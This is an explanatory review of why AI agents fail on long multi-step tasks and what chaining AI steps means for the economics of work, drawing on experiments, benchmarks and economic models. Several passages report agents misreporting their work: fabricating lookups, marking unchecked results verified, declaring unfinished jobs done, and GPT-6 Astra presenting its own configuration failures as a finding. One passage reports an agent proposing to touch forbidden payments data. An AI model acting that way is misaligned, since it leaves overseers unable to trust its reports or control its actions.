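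The test gave no clear sign of a declining hazard for any model in the main analyses of METR's public records of individual runs. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, it tended to suggest a rising hazard instead. To reduce the problem of shared faults, Zhao compared runs launched at different times. He found a rising hazard for all five such models in METR's older data and for three of the five he could test in the newer data. The newer result is fragile, because none of ten models clearly showed a rising hazard when he kept only tasks for which METR had timed people and used all pairs of runs.

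Zhao then tested the prefix assumption directly with chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplies a number by the next entry in one list, adds the next entry in another, and carries the result to the next step. A 24-step chain is the first half of a 48-step chain, so its steps should be equally hard in both. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning turned on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when it had to continue to step 48.

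Further experiments with fresh chains found gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points on the same model. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the task was extended to 96 steps. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued.

Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also seemed to lower accuracy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. In ordinary work, someone would first have to check that the intermediate value was right.

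The same steps can therefore become harder when they belong to a longer task. When researchers record only whether each task was completed, this tends to make the hazard appear to rise during a task. Nobody can yet tell from METR's data whether an agent's hazard actually rises, falls or stays level. Zhao's experiments were also limited to two small models and one kind of arithmetic, without tools. His longer chains started with bulkier material, which may not be true of longer agent tasks.

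### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's own mistakes can make its later steps less accurate. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

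The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the text was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too made more mistakes when it did. According to the researchers, this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

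Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

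The leading agents now reason before they act, so their past errors probably do less damage than they did to models that answered directly. But reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. In Zhao's results, Qwen3-8B did worse on the longer chains even though it was reasoning. An agent repairing software also needs its earlier decisions, so it can't ignore its past as a model adding numbers can. If one of those decisions was wrong, a new round of reasoning may start from the mistake.

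### Poor plans and lost constraints

Adding numbers from a list doesn't test most of what agents have to do. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a set of tests in which agents use websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps the agent could not skip, and the web and robot tasks by joining several tasks together. They ran agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models more than 3,100 times across over 700 tasks.

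Success rates held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for web agents and later for operating-system and database agents. If each added subtask carried the same chance of failure, the largest drop would come at the start. The later drop suggests that agents become less reliable as subtasks accumulate, although the added subtasks may also have been harder. The web and robot results are less relevant to long-horizon work because those tests joined independent tasks.

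The researchers sorted the failures into seven types, and four of them show particularly well how a long run goes wrong:

- **Poor plans.** An agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, so it had nothing to fall back on when the move failed.
- **Lost constraints.** A user told an agent never to touch the payments data. During a later clean-up, the agent proposed deleting an index there, although the instruction was still in its context.
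- **Failed memory.** An agent comparing contributors to a project lost the earlier counts when the history outgrew its context window.
- **Accumulated errors.** An agent built a table without filtering out deleted records, then used it for every later analysis, which inflated all the results.

A larger context window would help with the lost counts but not with the forgotten instruction, which the agent could still read. Someone building a harness might therefore store more text to address the lost counts, but repeat the instruction before risky actions to keep the agent from forgetting it.

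About 72.5% of the failures came from problems that arise during a run, including bad plans, misunderstood instructions and accumulated errors. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, lost constraints and false assumptions. An AI model classified the failures, and its reliability is uncertain. On 40 failed runs, its labels closely matched those of one human annotator (a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). A different expert might therefore have given a noticeably different breakdown.

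Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to fix these failures. Their models date from 2025, so the task lengths at which those agents failed are probably out of date, even if agents still fail in the same ways.

### Mistakes that agents could have caught

Agents often have the information they need to recover from a fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. An AI annotator read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did next.

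In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through a run, long before the result went visibly wrong. Across both collections, 42% of the faults were bad decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications (such as an agent reporting a lookup it had never performed), and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

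In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem rarely led to fixing it. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and in 34 the agents responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief, so the same loop returned in another form.

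The study includes only failed runs, so that result is less damning than it looks. It leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake, fixed it and completed the task, so the figures describe what goes wrong when agents fail to recover and can't show how often they do recover. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of nine steps in the larger group. The annotator's choice of origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one, but nobody has checked the annotator's other judgments against human ones.

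The same limits apply to the study's evidence on what might help. The annotator judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of runs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody has rerun the agents with these controls in place.

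Some failures had nothing to do with an agent's decisions. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Agents also stop too soon. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among the failures that single-step tests miss. In the trajectory study, the annotator found premature stopping in 22 of the 95 runs and missing or incomplete checks in 44. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a study of agents that use a computer's command line, describes a task to write a program that collects data from a web page. In some failed runs, the agent checked only rough features of the result and stopped while real defects remained.

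### Training on longer tasks

The $p^n$ decline also makes it harder to fix the problem by training agents on longer tasks. If reinforcement learning rewards only finished tasks, a model that gets 90% of its steps right earns a reward on 35% of its attempts at a ten-step task, but on only one in about 38,000 attempts at a 100-step task. Almost every attempt at the longer task then gets the same score, however good its individual steps were.

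*h1* (2025), which introduces a method for training models on longer reasoning problems, proves in a simplified model that the number of attempts needed for a useful training signal grows exponentially with the length of the task. Starting with short tasks and lengthening them in stages avoids that growth, and in that model it works as well as rewarding every correct step.

Longer tasks can be harder to learn even when the reasoning gets no harder. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in the number of actions required. Training on the longer versions was severely unstable. The models rarely found a successful sequence of actions, and it was hard to tell which of the many actions had made an attempt succeed or fail.

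The researchers reduced the number of decisions by letting agents bundle several actions into one, or by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. Training became more stable, and performance improved on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. The simple formula shows why this could work. If an agent replaces 100 decisions with ten, each still 99% reliable, its chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. But this assumes that a bundle is as reliable as a single action, and an agent that commits to ten actions at once can't react to the results in between.

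Models trained with these shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks, but that doesn't always happen. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly, but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history, its accuracy on each step after the fourth was 68.8% on the eight-step tasks. Four more steps at that rate give a 22% chance of success, so here $p^n$ is close to the observed 25%. The longer tasks also involved more and larger intermediate results, which may have caused some of the failures, as longer lists did in Zhao's experiments.

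Training agents to persist can make them worse at easier tasks. In the study of command-line agents, longer training horizons helped on tasks that required recovery from errors. But on a text-editing task, a version trained with a shorter horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds of action on average, while the version with the longest horizon succeeded in three and took 23. Eight attempts are too few to show which version was better, but there is a possible reason for the difference in the failed runs on the web-page task, where the agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the program trying to fix it.

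## Why can a completed sequence be worth more than its separate steps?

When an agent does only short tasks, somebody has to set up each one, check the result and pass it on. An agent that completes the whole sequence needs that attention only once. But agents fail more often on longer tasks, so whether this saves time overall depends on how reliable the agent is, how long a check takes and how much time a failed attempt wastes.

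### The model of independent tasks

Economists usually study automation by dividing production into tasks and asking whether a person or a machine should do each one. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) sets out the standard model, which assigns tasks by comparative advantage, so each one goes to whichever of the two does it at the lower cost. According to *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), when machines take over more tasks, costs fall, which raises productivity, and the people who did those tasks lose work.

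Tasks in this model can still affect each other through the market. If a product needs both design and assembly, cheap design is worth little while assembly is scarce. But the cost of one task doesn't depend on who did the task before it, so a firm can decide on each task separately and add up the savings. Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs make the same assumption, because they score an occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could speed up.

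### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It treats production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also pass its result straight to another AI step without anyone checking it.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the report, those three steps form a *chain*. For a chain that runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$, the expected human time is

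$$\frac{t_r^A}{\prod_{i=\ell}^{r} q_i}$$

Here $t_r^A$ is the time a person needs for one attempt, to prompt the AI and check the last step's output, and $q_i$ is the chance that the AI gets step $i$ right. The product in the denominator is the chance that the whole chain succeeds. A chain that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, and a person checks each one.

Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes 15 minutes, and an AI gets each step right with probability $q$. Checking every step separately takes $15/q$ minutes per step, or $45/q$ minutes in total. Checking only the final result takes $15/q^3$ minutes.

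| Success per step | Three separate checks | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 58% | 78 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 50% | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |

The two methods take equally long when the success rate per step is about 58% ($q^2 = 1/3$). Below that rate, the chain fails so often that repeating it takes more time than skipping the checks saves.

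If all the steps are alike, the formula also implies that human time per step is lowest in a chain of about $-1/\ln q$ steps. With 90% success per step, the best chain has nine or ten steps and takes 4.3 minutes of human time per step. With 99% success, it has about 100 steps and takes 25 seconds per step. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% saves about 9% of the human time if a person keeps checking every step, but about 90% if the firm also lengthens its chains.

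At the best task length, an attempt succeeds only about 37% of the time, so it can make sense to give an agent tasks longer than its 50% time horizon if a failed attempt wastes only the effort of checking it.

That result relies on the generous assumptions that steps fail independently, that the AI has unlimited attempts, and that those attempts are free, as under a flat subscription. It also assumes that the final check catches every error and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still save time if each added step lengthened the check, provided it added less time than the step would take on its own.

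### Steps that a person does better

When steps are chained, AI can end up doing a step that a person would do faster. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps, with times given here in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate | AI on this step alone, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
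| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes $4/(0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9)$, or 15.6 minutes, even though the chain fails about three times in four.

Automating the middle step is worthwhile only because it lets AI chain the first step to the last. Chaining just the middle and last steps takes 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 if a person does the middle step and AI does the last. But once AI does the middle step, including the first step in the chain adds less than a minute and saves 25.

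Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen to any step, however much better a person is at it, if the neighbouring steps have the right costs. The proof compares ways of arranging three adjacent steps while the rest of the work stays the same, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, two steps that AI does fairly well alternate with two that it does badly. No chain of AI steps is worthwhile, so a person does all four steps in 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. The number of steps that AI could do is the same in both orders.

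### Why small improvements can reorganise work

A gradual improvement in AI can suddenly change who does the work. Demirer and colleagues show this with a two-step job in which the AI's general quality, $\alpha$, runs from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds on the easy step with probability $\alpha$ and on the hard step with probability $\alpha^{11}$. A person takes 8 minutes to do the easy step by hand and 6 minutes to do the hard one.

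Until $\alpha$ reaches 0.50, a person does both steps in 14 minutes, so better AI saves no time. From 0.50 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person does the hard one, and the total falls slowly to a little over 10 minutes. Above 0.92, having AI do both steps as a chain takes the least time, and the total falls to 4 minutes as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

At 0.92, the benefit of further improvement becomes nearly thirty times larger, although the cost itself doesn't drop suddenly. The person's job also changes from doing the hard step to checking the end of the chain. A firm just below that threshold might reasonably conclude that better AI would help it little. Demirer and colleagues compare this to steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them.

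Over several years, firms can also change which tasks each job includes. A broad job requires many skills, and the firm has to pay the worker for all of them even while the worker is using only one. Splitting the job avoids this but adds hand-offs, in which one worker explains to the next what has happened so far. Chains reduce the skills a job requires, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but they can also make hand-offs cheaper. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

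### Do real workflows show chains?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI does and in what order people do them. They used O\*NET, the US database of occupations, which lists about 18,000 tasks but not their order, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence. They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), whose members record steps in the order they perform them. The catalogue covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes.

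The evidence of AI use comes from Anthropic's data on which occupational tasks people bring to Claude. The APQC steps have no such data, so each step was given the label of the most similar occupational task, if any was similar enough. As a result, only 4% of APQC steps were marked as done by AI, compared with 13% of the occupational tasks.

Steps done by AI occurred together more often than chance would explain. In the APQC data, the average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.16 steps long, compared with 1.09 when the steps were shuffled. The average run in the occupational data was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs in both datasets were only one step or task.

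AI was also more likely to do a task if it did the task just before or after it. Among similar tasks in different occupations, the likelihood was four to six percentage points higher after adjusting for the type of occupation or activity. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. The APQC data had too few comparable steps for this test.

The model also predicts that AI does less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered. This held in the APQC data but not clearly in the occupational data. The size of the APQC effect depended heavily on how similar two descriptions had to be for a step to be given the matching description's label. The effect was more than twice as large at one similarity cut-off as at a slightly lower one, though it was always in the predicted direction.

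The occupational results also depend on GPT-5-mini's ordering. When the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 documented APQC processes and asked the model to restore the order, it put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovered the full sequence for 24% of the processes. Its average rank correlation with the documented order (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Orderings from differently worded prompts agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.79, so the model's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy.

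Some of the model's mistakes came from misread labels. In records of travel claims at a university, it put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money. That was the second-to-last step, when the finance system requests the payment. Across that process, the model did no better than guessing. Some of the documented processes have no true order, which makes the model look worse than it is. But the same problem affects the occupational data, since many jobs don't follow one sequence.

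Even a perfect ordering would not prove that these runs are chains in the model's sense. Someone who uses Claude for two consecutive steps may read the first answer carefully before asking for the second, and the data can't show whether this happened. Neighbouring APQC steps may also have similar descriptions and therefore be labelled from the same task. Demirer and colleagues present their findings as associations, not causal effects. The findings are weak evidence for chaining, and they don't test whether firms reorganise abruptly when AI passes a threshold.

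### When the remaining human steps gain value

In the chain model, removing a person from the middle of a sequence lowers costs. Other economists have found reasons why the people who remain could become more valuable. They start from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a research review, quotes the economist David Autor's explanation that one failed step ruins the whole product, so making any step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

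Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. The qualities of the tasks multiply, and a task that the worker does by hand gets better with more time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, works through the case of a worker who divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks. Each task then has quality $ah/n$, where $a$ is the worker's productivity. If machines take over $k$ tasks at quality $\theta$, the worker can spend $h/(n-k)$ hours on each of the others. Output changes as follows:

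$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n \longrightarrow\; \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

A worker with $a = 1$ who divides eight hours equally among four tasks does each at quality 2, so output is $2^4 = 16$. If machines do two of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to $2^2 \times 4^2 = 64$. If the machines did their tasks only half as well as the worker had, output would still be $1^2 \times 4^2 = 16$.

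One example in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* is a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can give more care to strategy. The argument depends on whether more care improves the result. A better legal strategy may be worth a great deal, but an invoice correctly matched to an order gains nothing from another hour's attention. The chain model, in which steps either succeed or fail, suits work that only has to pass a check, while the O-ring model suits work that keeps gaining value as it gets better.

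The gain to workers may also end abruptly. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it. The essay on Gans and Goldfarb's model explains why employers may be especially keen to automate the last step. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The employer has to keep the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person, but saves the whole wage if it is the only task left. Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible option.

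Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs. If each worker can make ten times as many calculators but customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only a tenth as many workers.

### Slow feedback makes checking scarce

The chain model takes it for granted that a person can tell whether the final output is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this ability will become the main limit on what AI can add to the economy. They write the cost of verifying task $i$ as

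$$c_H(i) = w(S_{nm}) \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

where $t_{fb}(i)$ is the time before the true result becomes clear, $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience and $w$ is the checker's wage. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether backing a start-up was a mistake. Experience helps an expert judge the outcome sooner, but it also raises the expert's wage. If the wage rises faster than the expert's speed, checking becomes more expensive.

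When AI does a task more cheaply than a person but checking the output costs more than a firm will pay, the firm has a reason to use the output unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect it to grow because computing power increases much faster than the time and experience of human experts.

The formula charges the expert's wage for the entire wait, although an investor doesn't spend years examining one deal. The paper's justification is that the expert remains liable for as long as an error could go undetected. That is reasonable for a large, irreversible investment, but it exaggerates the cost of checking something small or reversible.

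Slow feedback can make chains look more attractive. Suppose each check in the three-step job takes a week. At 90% success per step, checking after every step would take 3.3 weeks on average, while checking only at the end of the chain would take 1.4. People in a hurry would choose the chain, but damage from a bad result could then spread for a week before they found out.

Better tests can relieve the shortage of human checkers. A programmer who writes an automatic test for refunds doesn't need to inspect refunds by hand after every change. But Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on one AI to check another, because both may miss the same errors. They also worry about a shortage of future experts. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work, and junior staff get less of that practice when AI does the work instead.

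### Who gains when AI works on its own

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) examines who benefits if AI can complete work independently instead of only giving advice. In its model, people differ in how much they know, and problems differ in difficulty. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who specialise in solving them and so spend their limited time where it matters most.

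If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain the most. They get help with hard problems and face no competition from AI for their routine work. Experts gain less, because AI can't take over routine work for them and competes with them in selling advice.

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can use it to do routine work at low cost. Its effect on the least knowledgeable depends on how capable it is. If its abilities are similar to those of today's routine workers, the least knowledgeable are worse off, because it competes with them and the best experts spend their time supporting AI instead of helping people. If its abilities match those of the experts, the least knowledgeable also benefit, because they can get expert help cheaply.

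Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would reduce output but help the least knowledgeable workers. Ide and Talamàs think this difference between autonomous and advisory AI could explain why some studies find that AI helps weaker workers most, while others find that it helps stronger ones.

The advantage of autonomy probably depends on agents knowing when they are stuck. In the model, workers can pass problems they cannot solve to somebody who knows more. Real agents sometimes report a half-finished job as done, and then nobody passes the problem on. A firm would have to pay people to look for such cases, which would reduce the gain in output.

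### When a long task is worth less than its parts

Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. If the steps are separate tasks of equal value, it delivers 90% of their total value on average. If they form a sequence that is useful only when complete, and nobody checks the work or tries again, it succeeds 35% of the time. The finished sequence would have to be worth at least 2.6 times as much as the ten separate results combined to deliver as much value on average. At 99% success per step, 1.1 times as much would be enough.

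Checking and trying again helps only if failures take little work to clean up. In the three-step job with 90% success per step, the chain saves about 29 minutes compared with separate checks, but it has an average of 0.37 failed attempts for each success. If every failed attempt leaves 80 minutes of clean-up that earlier checks would have prevented, the saving disappears. A bad draft is easy to throw away, but an agent that has emailed customers or deleted records can easily cause more than 80 minutes of work.

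A slow final check has the same effect. The chain in that example is worthwhile only if checking the end result takes less than about 36 minutes. Reviewing all three steps, at 15 minutes each, would take 45. A chain therefore saves time only when a reviewer can tell from the final result whether the earlier steps were right. A good software test often makes this possible, but a polished report may not reveal that the agent used the wrong data.

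Long chains are also risky when checks miss errors. Suppose a reviewer misses one bad result in five. With 90% success per step, a nine-step chain checked only at the end requires close to the least human work per step, but 24% of the results the reviewer accepts would be wrong. If the reviewer checked every step and missed errors at the same rate, about 18% of the finished jobs would contain an error. Checking only at the end would take about a fifth of the checking time, so the better choice depends on how much harm an error does.

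One missing step can remove most of a sequence's value. A company that has moved nine-tenths of its customer records to a new database may have to run both systems, which is worse than not having started. How much value remains depends on where the agent stops. Demirer and colleagues point out that a finished design or an approved specification is easy to hand to another worker, while someone who takes over partway through a step has to work out what the previous worker knew.

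The position of a step that AI can't do also affects checking time. Suppose a task has ten steps, of which AI does nine, with 95% success on each, and a person does the other. Each check takes 15 minutes. If the human step comes first or last, AI can do its nine steps in one chain, which takes an average of 24 minutes to check. If the human step comes in the middle, AI's steps split into two chains, which take an average of 38 minutes in total.

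The same problem can hold back a whole economy. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on economic growth, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. They limit it more when other tasks are poor substitutes for them, and less when people move quickly from automated work to the remaining tasks. That move is difficult when the remaining tasks require years of experience.

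## How much economic value have long-running agents produced?

Nobody has a credible estimate of the total value that long-running agents have produced. In a test on real freelance projects, the best agent completed about one in six well enough for a client to accept. US companies whose shares do well when agent use grows have advertised fewer junior jobs than other companies. Neither finding measures how much agents have produced.

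| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on paid work | Whether an agent's result is good enough to buy | Whether anyone uses the agent, and what checking costs |
| Use inside firms | Which work people actually hand over | What would have happened without the agent |
| Labour demand | Whether exposed firms or occupations hire less | Whether output rose, and what else affected hiring |
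| Economy-wide output | Whether people produce more per hour of work | How much of any change came from agents |

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. Its developers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gathered 550 projects from professionals on the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 240. Each consists of the client's brief and files and the finished work a professional delivered. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project (median 11.5) and charged an average of $632.60 (median $200).

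Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The majority decides, and a nearly finished project counts as a failure. The projects include jewellery models, animated adverts and floor plans, so evaluators often need specialist software to inspect them.

The best agent passed 2.5% of projects (six) when the test came out in late 2025 and 4.17% (ten) by June 2026, when Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that the number had "barely moved". The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. AI companies have released stronger models since.

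Some of that rise came from a better harness. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, could use more than 30 professional applications, and had a second agent that criticised each draft. They also had larger budgets than the $30 per project in the original tests.

An agent's work can look good enough to mislead a reviewer. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and didn't match the picture. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did, so a buyer who relied on such a judge would pay for a lot of unusable work.

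If anything, agents succeeded slightly more often on projects that took people longer. This is another reason to use human time only to compare similar tasks. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but agents still fail at it, while some digital art takes a person hours and an agent minutes. The evidence is thin, though, because the 38 successes include only a few in each range of project lengths.

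### What an accepted project costs

The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. Dividing each model's cap by its success rate gives the maximum cost per accepted project, including failed attempts.

| Model | Cap per attempt | Projects accepted | Maximum agent cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | About $950 |
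| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | About $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | About $800 |

The true costs are lower because the Center chose caps that most runs would not reach. But the table leaves out the time people spend checking the results.

Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. If the agent is equally likely to succeed whatever the project's price, the client avoids an average of $32 in freelancer fees on a $200 project and $100 on an average-priced project. Trying the agent first saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than that. At the freelancers' average rate of about $22 an hour, an hour and a half of checking would use up the saving on the $200 project, even if the agent were free.

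Scale Labs' own measure overstates cost savings because it counts a failed project as a saving of zero, even though the client has paid for the attempt and still needs a freelancer.

The result is very different if clients choose suitable projects. If a client chose a type of work on which Fable 5 succeeds 80% of the time, each accepted project would cost at most $188 in agent fees. Some clients could probably identify such work already, because early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

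### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on tasks from five categories of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded them on the checklist it would use for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%, and no leading model completed the tasks to that standard. Epoch has also described what was wrong with the work.

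A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the items it met may be the easier ones. The models suggested promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. They generally did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer made a simple one.

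GPT-6 Astra made a more dangerous mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed this finding.

Epoch removed one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once agents can do them makes the average a poor measure of progress, because it no longer counts those successes.

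An agent's unfinished work can still save time. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the Remote Labor Index, gave Dunham a hypothetical example in which an agent might cut a 30-minute task to ten minutes, with a person still reviewing the result. OpenAI's researchers keep delegating two-to-four-hour tasks to agents that complete fewer than half of them unaided, which suggests that they find the attempts worthwhile.

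### Running a simulated business

These tests end when the agent hands in its work. In a business, each decision changes the conditions for the next one. *EcoGym* (2026), from an AI team at the electronics company OPPO, extends the idea of Vending-Bench to three simulated businesses that run for up to 365 days.

In the vending business, the agent can take four actions a day to find products, order stock and change prices. Deliveries take time, and the agent has to work out how demand responds to prices and seasons. A chatbot can easily answer that ice cream sells better in summer, but the agent has to order it before summer, keep enough cash to pay for it, and notice if its last price rise drove customers away.

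The other two businesses are a content platform and freelance work. The platform loses all its users if the agent does nothing. In freelance work, failing a job raises the agent's simulated stress, and too much stress can cause a series of further failures.

No model did best at all three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro ended the vending year with an average net worth of 11,275, more than ten times GPT-5.2's 1,062. GPT-5 Mini came last in vending with 475 but earned the most as a freelancer, with 2,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most users to the content platform but earned only 61 as a freelancer.

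These rankings are uncertain because the researchers ran the freelance and platform tests only once in the main comparison, and vending results varied widely between runs. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Each agent could see only its last 128 steps, or about a month of vending decisions, and this limit may explain some of the weak results. The simulation tests whether an agent can manage a business, but no real customer bought anything, so it doesn't show that any agent has made money.

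### Do companies exposed to agents advertise fewer jobs?

Few companies disclose how much they use agents, so *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) infers it from share prices. The paper starts with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. The paper counts tokens as agentic when the model's response ends by calling a tool. Agentic tokens rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter's total in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later, and their monthly volume grew about 200-fold.

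For each company, the researchers then estimate

$$r_{i,\tau} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_\tau + \gamma_i r_{m,\tau} + \varepsilon_{i,\tau}$$

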